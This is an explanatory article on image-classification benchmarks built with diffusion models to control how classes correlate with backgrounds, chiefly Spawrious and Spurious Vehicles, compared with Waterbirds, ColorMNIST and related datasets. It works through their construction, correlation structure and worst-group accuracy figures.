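# Diffusion-generated image benchmarks with controlled correlations between class and context

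## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on context, and how was this first tested?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog. It learns from images labeled with the correct class. These images also show the object's context, which is everything else in the picture, including the background and any other objects. Researchers measure how much a classifier depends on context using benchmarks, which are shared datasets for comparing classifiers. Newer benchmarks use images that a text-to-image model generates from written descriptions, so their builders can choose the object and the setting separately. *Spawrious* (Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known example, with four dog breeds and six backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and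 Schweighofer, 2026) applied the idea to vehicles.

Lynch and colleagues show a picture of a bulldog in front of mountains that their classifier labelled a dachshund. In the training images for that experiment, only dachshunds had mountains behind them, while bulldogs appeared in the jungle or on a beach. The other errors followed the same pattern. The most frequent was labelling dachshunds as labradors, and the dachshunds in the test stood in snow, where only labradors had appeared during training. Lynch and colleagues conclude that the classifier relied heavily on the background.

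### The basic terms

The link between dachshunds and mountains is a spurious correlation, an association between a class and a feature that does not define the class. Such an association holds in the training data but can fail elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In its thought experiment, most cow photographs come from green pastures and most camel photographs from deserts, so a network can keep its training error low by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

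The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) represents each training example as a triple (x, y, a), where x is the image, y its class and a its spurious attribute. The spurious attribute is a labelled context feature that correlates with a class, such as "snow" or "mountains". All images with the same pair (y, a), such as corgis on snow, form a group, so four breeds and six backgrounds give 24 possible groups. A minority group, such as cows on sand, is rare in the training data and goes against the correlation.

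Ye and colleagues describe the spurious attribute as "non-predictive" of the class, which is confusing at first because the attribute predicts the class very well in the training data. But it has no causal link to the class, which is how Roder and Schweighofer define it.

Some methods also need the training data divided into labelled environments, each with a different mix of groups. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of the cows on pasture in one and 90% in the other. This difference is evidence that pasture is an unstable predictor of cows. Pooling and shuffling the two sets removes that evidence.

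Ordinary training does pool them. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) looks for the classifier f with the lowest average loss over all n training images,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong or unsure answer. The formula contains no a, so groups play no part in it, and a rare group contributes little to the sum.

The usual score, average accuracy, has the same limitation. It is the share of all test images that the classifier gets right. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's accuracy on the test group where it does worst. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 pictures of cows and camels.

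| Group | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 470 | 98.9% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 5 | 20.0% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 465 | 97.9% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 10 | 40.0% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95.0% |

The average accuracy is 95% and the worst-group accuracy is 20%. A hypothetical background-only classifier, which guesses the animal from the grass or sand alone, would also get 950 of these pictures right, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The average on this test set therefore can't distinguish a classifier that has learned something about cows from one that uses only the background. If the groups were equally large, the first classifier's four accuracies would average 64%, so the average depends a good deal on the make-up of the test set.

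A classifier can learn to rely on the background even when the animal is visible. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) use an artificial problem to illustrate one way this can happen. Every example has a core feature that identifies the class almost without error, a spurious feature that agrees with the class most of the time, and 1,200 noise features. They scaled up the spurious feature so that a model learns it faster than the core one. A model trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM) then used the spurious feature to classify the majority groups, where it agrees with the class, and memorised the minority examples, where it doesn't, by their noise. The model fitted the training data but did badly on new minority examples, even though the core feature would have identified their class almost perfectly.

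### When context is a reasonable guide

Context can help a classifier recognize objects, as it helps people. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) note in *Noise or Signal* that a viewer may need the background when the object is blurry or distorted. A brown smudge in a tree, for example, is more likely to be a squirrel than a seal. If a classifier will only be used on images with the same mix of classes and settings as its training data, ignoring the setting makes it less accurate. Xiao and colleagues saw this loss of accuracy when they trained a network on images with randomly assigned backgrounds. The network handled changes of background well but was less accurate on the original photographs.

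Lynch and colleagues draw the line where a feature alone is enough to trigger a class that isn't in the picture. The bulldog example comes close, because the picture contained no dachshund, but it did contain a dog, so the mountains alone didn't cause the error. In practice the benchmarks measure reliance more simply, by breaking the association between class and context and counting how many answers go wrong. Whether the reliance matters depends on where the classifier is meant to be used, and it clearly matters for a product that will be given pictures of bulldogs in the mountains.

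### Waterbirds and other early tests

Arjovsky and colleagues designed one of the simplest tests, ColorMNIST. It takes MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, and colours each digit red or green so that colour correlates with class in training. The correlation is reversed in the test data. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two binary features, one of which represents colour. When that feature indicates the wrong class in 90% of test cases, the predictor trained by empirical risk minimization (ERM) has a 90% error rate.

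Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, brought the idea to photographs with Waterbirds, which became one of the most used benchmarks in the field. The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes a mask marking the exact pixels of every bird. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, puffins and mallards, as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. To make each composite image, they cut a bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs of locations. Water scenes were oceans and natural lakes, and land scenes were bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class got the matching scene.

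| Training group | Images | Share of its class |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 95% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 5% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 95% |

Sagawa and colleagues split each class evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation set (held-out images for choosing among trained models) and the test set. With the training proportions, the rare groups would have had too few birds for a stable measurement. They could balance the groups only because they controlled how the images were made. They also studied celebrity photographs, where they could not produce more examples of a rare group.

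Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with ERM until it classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. On the test images, its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%, as we would expect if it had memorised the rare examples. They computed the average by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the training data, so waterbirds on land count for about 1.2% of it, and a network that missed every one of them could still score 98.8%. Roder and Schweighofer instead report the plain share of test images classified correctly, so the two papers' average accuracies are not comparable, but the weighting doesn't affect worst-group accuracy.

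Xiao and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds in a different way. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, sorts images from ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle. They made versions of the images without the object, without the background, and with the object pasted onto a background from another image. Networks trained only on backgrounds classified roughly 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. They also searched for the most misleading background for each object, and for 87.5% of objects they found one that made the network name the background's class. This is a worst case, since backgrounds in ordinary photographs aren't chosen to mislead the network.

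### Why researchers wanted generated images

Xiao and colleagues warn that their mixed images may have rough edges and traces of the old background, so they built a control. In one version, each object sits on a background from another image of the same class, and in a second, the background comes from a random class. Both versions have pasting artifacts, so the difference in accuracy between them isolates the effect of a background from the wrong class. A ResNet50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the untouched photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Changing the background class therefore lowered accuracy by 6 points, while cutting and pasting had already lowered it by about 14. Some of those 14 points may come from a poor fit between object and scene, such as the wrong scale, rather than from the edges. A raw drop in accuracy on composites thus combines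 reliance on background with difficulty recognizing odd-looking images. Waterbirds has pasted images in both training and test, which should reduce the problem, but its birds still don't belong to their scenes.

Lynch and colleagues want photo-realistic images and complex backgrounds, so they find ColorMNIST too simple to represent the correlations in real photographs. They also criticize Waterbirds for having only two classes, since a classifier can often be right by accident. Errors are also hard to interpret with two classes, because a misclassified landbird is always labeled "waterbird", whatever caused the mistake. With four breeds, the wrong label can indicate which background caused the error, as the labrador and dachshund errors did.

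They also considered Waterbirds close to solved. GroupDRO, a training method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss, had reached 90.5% worst-group accuracy in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, and 91.4% after a wider search over settings in the same paper. The case for saturation is weaker than these results imply, because GroupDRO reached only 82.2% when Roder and Schweighofer reran it on Waterbirds in 2026. They chose when to stop training by plain validation accuracy, without looking at groups, which is closer to the position of someone who doesn't know which correlation could mislead the classifier.

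Idrissi and colleagues raised a more awkward possibility, that the benchmark needed no special method at all. They compared GroupDRO with simple ways of balancing the training data, either by discarding images from the larger classes or groups or by drawing images from the smaller ones more often. These were their worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
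| ERM, carefully tuned | 85.5% |
| Equal classes | 82.4% (discarding), 86.1% (resampling) |
| Equal groups | 89.1% (discarding), 87.6% (resampling) |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% |

The most striking entry is 89.1%, which Idrissi and colleagues got by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. This left 56 images in each of four groups, or 224 of the original 4,795. A network pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on those 224 images did at least as well as GroupDRO did with the full set. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that either the tasks are too easy or the methods that keep all the data make poor use of it, and they asked whether the benchmarks of the time reflected a real problem.

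The table doesn't quite support Lynch and colleagues, who cite this work as evidence that class balancing removes most of the difficulty of Waterbirds. Balancing the classes did about as well as tuned ERM or slightly worse, and the gain came from balancing the groups. Much of the difficulty had gone before any balancing, since ERM scored 85.5% here against 60.0% in the original paper. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels for the validation images. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method, across their four datasets (two of images and two of text). So balancing and tuning do remove much of the difficulty of Waterbirds, provided someone has already identified and labelled the spurious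 attribute.

The last complaint is that Waterbirds has only a one-to-one correlation, in which each class is tied to its own background. Lynch and colleagues argue that reality often ties a set of classes to a set of backgrounds, a many-to-many correlation, so the background reveals the set but not the class. In their hypothetical example, one group of animal species in Russia spends the summer in an eastern tundra and forest while another lives around a western lake and mountain, and by winter the two groups have traded places. None of the earlier benchmarks they compared had training and test sets for such a swap. Waterbirds also doesn't test combinations of class and background that are missing from training, because all four of its combinations appear there, though one has only 56 images. Spawrious includes both kinds of correlation, and its tests pair dog breeds with backgrounds they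 never had in training.

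## How does an image generator produce a benchmark with chosen backgrounds?

For Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues needed thousands of pictures of each dog breed in each setting, such as dachshunds in the jungle. Photographs like that are hard to find, so they generated the pictures from written prompts with a diffusion model.

Developers train a diffusion model on images with captions. They mix random noise into an image and train a network to predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. At noise level t the network receives

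xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε,

where x₀ is the original image and ε is the noise. As t rises, aₜ shrinks and bₜ grows. The training loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate the noise given the prompt, and removes part of it. It repeats this, often for dozens of steps, until a clean image is left. The prompt influences every step, so the image gradually comes to match it. Different starting noise gives a different image, so one prompt can produce as many corgis as a researcher wants. Stable Diffusion, the model behind Spawrious, does this work on a compressed version of the image and converts the result to pixels at the end.

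### The requirements for Spawrious

Lynch and colleagues set six requirements for their benchmark. Three of them, photo-realistic images, detailed backgrounds and more than two classes, address their criticisms of ColorMNIST and Waterbirds. Photo-realism also matters because current networks already have trouble with cartoons, sketches and artificially damaged pictures, so a low score on those might have nothing to do with context. The classes should look alike, while the images within each class should vary, so that the task isn't trivial. The training data should come in several environments. The benchmark should also have several levels of difficulty, since a user might choose a method that needs a lot of computation only if it succeeds on hard problems.

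The classes are dog breeds because the benchmark needs classes that look alike. Lynch and colleagues took the idea from two subsets of ImageNet. Imagenette has ten objects that are easy to tell apart, while ImageWoof has only dog breeds and is harder to classify. The variation within each breed comes from the wording of the prompts. The environments and difficulty levels depend on which breeds and backgrounds go into each training and test set, not on the generator.

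### From prompt to labelled image

Every Spawrious prompt follows the same template:

one [fur] [animal] [pose] [location], [time of day]

The prompt has an animal slot for the class and a location slot for the spurious attribute. Lynch and colleagues chose the six locations (desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach and mountain) after trying dozens of combinations of place and time and dropping those that looked too simple. A fixed string of style words follows the slots, including "highly detailed", "hyperrealistic", "cinematic" and "close up". These words probably make the pictures more polished than ordinary snapshots of dogs.

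The other slots vary the pictures within a group. Fur can be black, brown, white or unspecified, and the dog can be sitting, running or in no stated pose. The list of times has six entries: pale sunrise, sunset, rainy day, foggy day, and "bright sunny day" twice. That gives 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 prompts for each breed and location. If the repeated entry isn't a misprint, only 60 of the 72 prompts are distinct, and 24 of the 72 ask for bright sun. This shouldn't help a classifier identify the breed from the weather, since every breed and location uses the same list.

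Suppose the random draw gives brown, corgi, running, snow and foggy day. The prompt is something like "one brown corgi running in the snow, foggy day", plus the style words. Stable Diffusion v1.4 generates an image from it, and the captioning model ViT-GPT2 then briefly describes the image without access to the prompt. A script searches the caption for keywords such as "dog". If the caption is "a brown dog running through the snow", the image goes into the dataset as a corgi on snow. If Stable Diffusion has drawn only the landscape and the caption is "a snowy field with trees", the script discards the image. Lynch and colleagues added this filter because some of their images lacked the dog.

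The labels come from the prompt, so nobody has to identify the breed in each picture. But a label is correct only if the generator drew the requested breed, and the filter can't check this because the word "dog" fits all four breeds. The filter does seem to work for its main purpose. When Roder and Schweighofer ran SAM3, a model that finds and outlines a named object, on Spawrious, it found a dog in more than 99.9% of the images.

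Lynch and colleagues report that the finished dataset has 152,064 images of 224 × 224 pixels. It is made up of two datasets, one-to-one and many-to-many, each with 3,168 images for every combination of breed and location. That would be 44 images per prompt if they were spread evenly over the 72 prompts for each combination. The total is 2 × 4 × 6 × 3,168, where the 4 and the 6 seem to be the numbers of breeds and locations. Lynch and colleagues label them as environments and difficulties, but they describe only three difficulty levels for each type of correlation.

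### Spurious Vehicles

Roder and Schweighofer followed the same plan in June 2026 with a newer generator and far fewer images. Their four classes are types of car with similar shapes, and their contexts are the places where people drive them.

| | Spawrious | Spurious Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | FLUX.1-schnell |
| Classes | bulldog, dachshund, labrador, corgi | sedan, minivan, SUV, pickup truck |
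| Contexts | desert, jungle, dirt, snow, beach, mountain | urban, highway, rural, off-road |
| Possible groups | 24 | 16 |
| Images per group | 3,168 in each of two datasets | 256 |
| Total images | 152,064 | 4,096 |
| Image size | 224 × 224 | 512 × 512 |
| Filter | caption keywords | none described |

FLUX.1-schnell is built for speed, and Roder and Schweighofer used only four denoising steps per image. They ran a quantized copy, which stores the network's weights at lower precision to save memory. They also set the guidance scale to 0.0, which turns off an extra calculation that strengthens the prompt's effect, though the model still uses the prompt at every step.

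The two datasets differ most in what the prompts hold constant. Lynch and colleagues vary the dog's pose and coat, while Roder and Schweighofer ask for the same framing and viewing angle in every picture. Fixed framing prevents the camera angle from becoming a second clue to the class. But it also makes the vehicles within a class more alike, so the dataset covers less of the variety found on real roads.

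Half of the 4,096 images are for training and validation, and the other half are for testing, in eight groups of 256. For a group of that size, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for a group of 3,168. Small differences in worst-group accuracy on Spurious Vehicles therefore mean little, although large ones are still informative.

### Earlier uses of image generators

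Lynch and colleagues present Spawrious as an extension of earlier work that used generated images to find the mistakes of existing classifiers. One example is Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, who examined a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They generated images of a class with a plain prompt, such as "a realistic photograph of a fly", and collected the ones that the network got wrong. A captioning model then produced descriptions of those images. They used the descriptions as new prompts and looked for a description z of class y that made errors more common:

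P(f(x) ≠ y | z, y) > P(f(x) ≠ y | y).

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x. The rates below count only serious errors, excluding confusions between closely related classes. Each arrow runs from the plain prompt to the prompt with the added detail.

| Class | Added detail | All serious errors | One particular error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | snow leopard: 0.00022% → 0.0032% |
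| Fly | on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | bee: 0.0014% → 0.72% |
| Crayfish | in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | chainlink fence: 0.00047% → 1.73% |

A flower in the image makes the network about 500 times more likely to label a fly as a bee, but the network still makes this error on fewer than one fly in a hundred. The increases are large mainly because the starting rates are tiny. Wiles and colleagues generated images until they had 20 examples of each error. For flies on the plain prompt, that works out at about 1.4 million images, more than anyone could have photographed for the purpose. They also found similar failures in real pictures from Google Image Search, which is good evidence that the errors weren't due only to the images being generated.

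Wiles and colleagues start from a trained classifier and search for contexts that mislead it, whereas Lynch and colleagues, who created Spawrious, choose the misleading context in advance and train a classifier on images that contain it. Both groups use the same kinds of tools, but Spawrious uses captions only to reject bad images.

Kattakinda, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Invariant Learning via Diffusion Dreamed Distribution Shifts*, built a dataset called D3S to provide training images in which object and background are unrelated, so that a classifier would have no correlation to exploit. They pasted an object onto a background template, as in Waterbirds, but used the result only as a guide. They added noise to the pasted picture at a strength of 0.9, where 1 would be pure noise, and Stable Diffusion turned it back into a clean image with the help of a text prompt. With that much noise,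 little more than the rough layout and colours of the paste can survive, so the model redraws the edges and lighting.

D3S has 120,000 images covering all 1,000 ImageNet classes on 10 backgrounds, or about 12 for each combination. It is much broader than Spawrious but has far too few images per combination to train on a chosen correlation in the same way. Kattakinda and colleagues had people check 20,000 of the images, and 17,866 passed, so about one in nine failed even though the model was given a picture of the object.

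### When the prompt changes more than the background

A prompt can introduce unintended changes. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) tested an ImageNet classifier on plates in the grass. With images from an ordinary Stable Diffusion prompt, the classifier was right only 2% of the time. Almost all of these plates were empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. When Vendrow and colleagues generated plates that resembled those in ImageNet, accuracy was 90% without the grass and 75% with it. For empty plates it was 6%. Their photographs of real plates with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that the lack of food caused the low accuracy.

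To generate plates like those in ImageNet, the researchers used Textual Inversion, a method for teaching an image generator a new word. For each of the 1,000 classes, they froze the generator and adjusted only the numbers that represent the new word, until prompts containing it produced images similar to the ImageNet photographs of that class. They could then use the new word for "plate" in a prompt about grass and get a plate closer to ImageNet's than the ordinary word would give.

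Their filter is stricter than the one for Spawrious, because it checks the setting as well as the object. It uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. Each image must match both "a photo of a plate" and "a photo in the grass" well enough. These are some of the shares that passed:

| Prompt | Images kept |
|---|---|
| Object alone | 92.6% |
| In the grass | 80.3% |
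| In the snow | 73.2% |
| On the beach | 62.9% |
| In the rain | 48.3% |
| With a person | 29.9% |

More than a quarter of the snow images failed at least one check. This figure can't be used to estimate how many snow pictures in Spawrious lack snow, because Vendrow and colleagues used all 1,000 ImageNet classes, many of which are much odder in snow than a dog is. They also set the threshold for the object check so that a fifth of real ImageNet photographs would fail, which means the filter certainly discards some good images. Generated images with no added setting passed the object check more often than real photographs did (92.6% against 80%), which suggests that the generator draws rather typical examples of each class.

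A flaw like the empty plates would do less harm in Spawrious. Its training and test images come from the same generator and template, so an unusual way of drawing bulldogs would appear in both. The flaw would matter only if the location changed how the dog was drawn. For example, if Stable Diffusion gave dogs in the snow thicker coats, the coat would change along with the background, and a classifier might fail because of either one.

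### Generating the whole image or repainting the background

We can write a Spawrious image as

x = G(c, s, z, ε),

where G is the generator, c the breed, s the location, z the remaining words of the prompt and ε the starting noise. A researcher can change s and keep everything else, even the noise, but this doesn't guarantee the same dog in a new place. The generator redraws the entire picture from the new prompt. Le, Lal and Howard (2023), in *COCO-Counterfactuals*, give the example of a small child lounging with a remote in his hand. If the prompt has "toy" in place of "remote", the child's face, posture and clothes may change too, and so may the room.

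Le and colleagues reduced these changes with Prompt-to-Prompt, which generates two images together. The generator's attention maps determine which words affect which parts of the picture, and Prompt-to-Prompt uses the same maps for both images during some of the denoising steps. Sharing the maps for more steps keeps the images more alike, but can also prevent the change described in the prompt. The right number of shared steps varies from picture to picture, so Le and colleagues generated 100 image pairs for each pair of captions, varying the number at random, and used CLIP to pick the best pair. They started with 24,508 pairs of captions, generated about 2.45 million pairs of images, and kept 17,410 pairs.

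The results were still imperfect. Annotators who saw each image with both captions picked the right one 79% of the time for images with the original caption, but only 67% of the time for images with the altered one. Le and colleagues suggest that sharing attention maps may have kept some details of the altered caption out of the image. Because they changed objects rather than backgrounds, these figures don't apply directly to a benchmark like Spawrious. Changing the background would probably require even less sharing, because more of the image has to change.

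Repainting avoids the problem by keeping the object from a real photograph. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, first use a detection model, Grounding DINO, to draw a box around the object named by the class label. A segmentation model, SAM, then marks the object's exact pixels. Finally FLUX.1-Fill, a diffusion model that fills in missing parts of a picture, redraws everything else from a prompt such as "lake", "mountain" or "forest". If m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the new image is approximately

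x′ = m · x + (1 − m) · b,

where x is the original photograph and b is the new background. The same formula describes a Waterbirds composite. The difference is that b in Waterbirds is an existing photograph that takes no account of the bird, whereas FLUX.1-Fill draws the scene around the object and can give it suitable ground to stand on.

Yadav and colleagues make four such versions of every training image and leave the validation and test images unchanged. They want to train better classifiers, but the same procedure could produce test images for a benchmark. A major advantage would be that the object stays the same. If a classifier recognizes a bird in a forest but fails on the same bird by a lake, the new background must be responsible, provided the mask was accurate. The breed or species label would also be as reliable as the original photograph's.

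Repainting backgrounds requires real photographs, and each object keeps its original pose, size and lighting, so a bird lit by a low sun stays lit that way in a dark forest. If the mask leaves out a foot, the generator may draw a different one, and if the mask includes some water around the bird, that water stays in the new image. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sensitive to the quality and diversity of the generated versions, and plan to work on filtering them.

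An image generator can also keep the background and replace the object. *DDB Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) does this for photographs in which dogs and cats tend to appear with particular objects. It replaces dogs with cats and cats with dogs, so that each animal also appears in the other's usual surroundings. Yadav and colleagues object that this preserves the original backgrounds, along with any misleading clues they contain. The objection is less serious if the swaps go in both directions, since a classifier can't use a background to distinguish dogs from cats if it appears equally often with both.

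Generating whole images is easier for a benchmark with thousands of images in every group. Lynch and colleagues could make bulldogs in any pose and place without first finding photographs of them, and the dogs have no cut edges. But the dogs in the snow are different dogs from those in the jungle, so researchers can use Spawrious to compare a classifier's average accuracy across settings, but not to find out how it would have classified the same dog somewhere else. Comparing averages is fair only if the generator draws the breeds equally clearly in every setting.

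## How are class and background correlated, and how strongly?

The correlation in Spawrious depends on which groups Lynch and colleagues put in the training set and which in the test set. They formally defined two arrangements, one-to-one and many-to-many.

### One-to-one correlation

Lynch and colleagues write S for the background of an image and C for its class. The definition assumes equally many backgrounds and classes, and gives each background sᵢ a partner class cᵢ. The indicator 1(S = sᵢ) equals 1 for an image with background sᵢ and 0 for any other image, and 1(C = cᵢ) works the same way for the class. A one-to-one correlation requires, for every i,

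corr_train(1(S = sᵢ), 1(C = cᵢ)) > 0 and corr_test(1(S = sᵢ), 1(C = cᵢ)) < 0.

Each background is more common with its partner class than with the other classes in the training set, and less common in the test set. The definition depends only on the signs of these correlations, so even a weak correlation would meet it. Waterbirds doesn't strictly meet it, because its balanced test set makes the test correlation zero instead of negative, but Lynch and colleagues still count it as one-to-one.

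The split called O2O-Easy is one of three one-to-one splits in Spawrious:

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 97% desert, 3% beach | 87% desert, 13% beach | 100% dirt |
| Dachshund | 97% jungle, 3% beach | 87% jungle, 13% beach | 100% snow |
| Labrador | 97% dirt, 3% beach | 87% dirt, 13% beach | 100% desert |
| Corgi | 97% snow, 3% beach | 87% snow, 13% beach | 100% jungle |

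All four breeds appear on the beach equally often, so the beach gives no information about the breed. In training, each of the other backgrounds appears with only one breed. In the test, bulldogs and labradors swap backgrounds, as do dachshunds and corgis, so no combination of breed and background in the test occurs in training.

Lynch and colleagues' released code uses 3,168 images of each breed in each environment. Environment 1 has 3,072 images of bulldogs in the desert and 96 on the beach, while environment 2 has 2,756 in the desert and 412 on the beach. Across all breeds, 2,032 of the 25,344 training images show a beach. The code takes the two environments from separate halves of the image collection, so no image appears in both.

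### Many-to-many correlation

For the second kind, Lynch and colleagues divide the backgrounds into two sets, S₁ and S₂, and the classes into two sets, C₁ and C₂. They require, for j = 1 and j = 2,

corr_train(1(S ∈ Sⱼ), 1(C ∈ Cⱼ)) = 1 and corr_test(1(S ∈ Sⱼ), 1(C ∈ Cⱼ)) = −1.

In training, every image of a class in C₁ has a background from S₁, and every image of a class in C₂ has a background from S₂. Every test image reverses this pairing. This definition is much stricter than the first because it requires a perfect correlation, with no shared backgrounds or minority groups.

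Spawrious always puts bulldogs with dachshunds and labradors with corgis. This is one of its three many-to-many splits:

| Breed | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog | 100% dirt | 100% jungle | 50% snow, 50% beach |
| Dachshund | 100% jungle | 100% dirt | 50% snow, 50% beach |
| Labrador | 100% snow | 100% beach | 50% dirt, 50% jungle |
| Corgi | 100% beach | 100% snow | 50% dirt, 50% jungle |

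Within one environment, the background still identifies the breed. The many-to-many pattern appears when both environments are combined, because a picture with a dirt background is then equally likely to show a bulldog or a dachshund.

Roder and Schweighofer made only a many-to-many version of Spurious Vehicles, with half of its groups in the training set and the other half in the test set.

### What would a background-only classifier score?

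Suppose a background-only classifier has learned how often each breed appears with each background. In environment 1 of a one-to-one split it gets the 97% of images with a breed's own background right. On the shared background it can only guess among four breeds, so its accuracy is

0.97 + 0.03/4 = 0.9775, or 97.75%.

In environment 2 the same sum is 0.87 + 0.13/4, or 90.25%.

We can also calculate the correlation itself. For two yes-or-no properties A and B, such as "desert" and "bulldog", it is

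(P(A and B) − P(A)P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B))).

In environment 1 of O2O-Easy, every desert picture (A) shows a bulldog (B), so P(A and B) and P(A) are both 0.97/4 = 0.2425, while P(B) is 0.25. This gives a correlation of 0.98. The other values in the table come from the same formula.

| Images | Background-only accuracy | Correlation of one background with one breed | Correlation of a background pair with a breed pair |
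|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, environment 1 | 97.75% | 0.98 | – |
| One-to-one, environment 2 | 90.25% | 0.91 | – |
| One-to-one, both environments | 94% | 0.95 | – |
| One-to-one, fully swapped test | 0% | −0.33 | – |
| Many-to-many, both environments | 50% | 0.33 | 1 |
| Many-to-many, test | 0% | −0.33 | −1 |

For comparison, the Waterbirds training counts give a correlation of about 0.87 between class and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 95% on the Waterbirds training set and 50% on the balanced test set. On a fully swapped Spawrious test set, it would score 0%, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Relying on the background therefore lowers average accuracy much more on Spawrious than on Waterbirds.

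The test correlation is only −0.33, even though every guess is wrong, because it can't go any lower with four equally common breeds. In the O2O-Easy test, a desert picture is never a bulldog, but a picture with any other background is a bulldog only one time in three.

Background alone gives only 50% accuracy on a many-to-many training split, so a classifier has to use the dogs' appearance to do well. In Lynch and colleagues' experiments, every training method reached 98–99% in-distribution accuracy. That is only a few points above the background-only accuracy for a one-to-one split, but nearly twice that for a many-to-many split, so the networks trained on many-to-many splits must have learned to tell some dogs apart.

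But they only had to tell bulldogs from dachshunds and labradors from corgis. A classifier that used the background to choose the pair of breeds, and then the dog to choose within the pair, would get every training image right and every test image wrong. For example, given a test image of a bulldog in the snow, it would choose between labrador and corgi.

In Spawrious, the dog is always a better clue to the class than the background, provided the generator drew the requested breed, and a network that recognised the breeds perfectly would gain nothing from the background. In ColorMNIST, a network may gain training accuracy by using colour. According to *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026), the ColorMNIST labels are flipped at random with a probability of 25%, so a classifier that uses only the digit's shape can't expect to get more than 75% right.

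Lynch and colleagues say that many-to-many correlations can't be broken down into one-to-one correlations, but their formal definitions don't quite support this. In the split above, we can match dirt with bulldogs, jungle with dachshunds, snow with labradors and beach with corgis. Each match has a correlation of 0.33 in training and −0.33 in the test, which satisfies the one-to-one definition. They are right that this description is incomplete, because the four correlations of 0.33 don't show that each pair of breeds is perfectly correlated with a pair of backgrounds.

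### What can a method learn from two environments?

Lynch and colleagues made the one-to-one environments different so that a robustness method could detect that the correlation is spurious. A classifier that relies entirely on the background gets 2.25% of the images wrong in environment 1 and 9.75% in environment 2, while one that recognizes the dogs should do equally well in both. A method that gives more weight to the environment with the higher loss would train more on environment 2, which has over four times as many beach pictures, the only ones in which the background gives no information about the class.

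The signal is weaker than it seems, because in Spawrious the chance that a picture with a given background shows a given breed is the same in both environments. In both environments of O2O-Easy, every desert picture shows a bulldog, and each breed appears in 25% of beach pictures. Only the proportion of pictures with the uninformative beach background changes. In the example of cows and camels from two countries, by contrast, the chance that an animal on grass is a cow can differ between the countries, as long as some camels stand on grass too.

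This matters for invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for the cow problem. IRM trains a model to use features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The background meets that condition here because the best guess from it is the same in both environments. Lynch and colleagues name IRM as one of the methods that should benefit from the change in proportions, but in this idealized case the change does not make the background fail IRM's condition. A real network may behave differently because it learns from the dog and the background at the same time.

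In the many-to-many split above, dirt appears with bulldogs in environment 1 and with dachshunds in environment 2, so a method that compares the environments can detect that the link between dirt and either breed is unstable. But no training image in either environment shows dirt with any other breed. To detect that the link between the pair of breeds and the pair of backgrounds is also spurious, a method needs other information, such as a mask that separates the dog from its background.

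Many users won't compare environments. The example script that Lynch and colleagues provide combines both environments into a single training set and sets aside a random part of it for validation. The validation images then have the same correlation as the training images, so validation accuracy won't reveal whether a model relies on the background pair.

### Easy, Medium and Hard

The three difficulty levels differ only in which backgrounds go with which breeds, not in how strong the correlation is. All one-to-one splits use 97% and 87%, and all many-to-many splits have a perfect correlation between the pairs.

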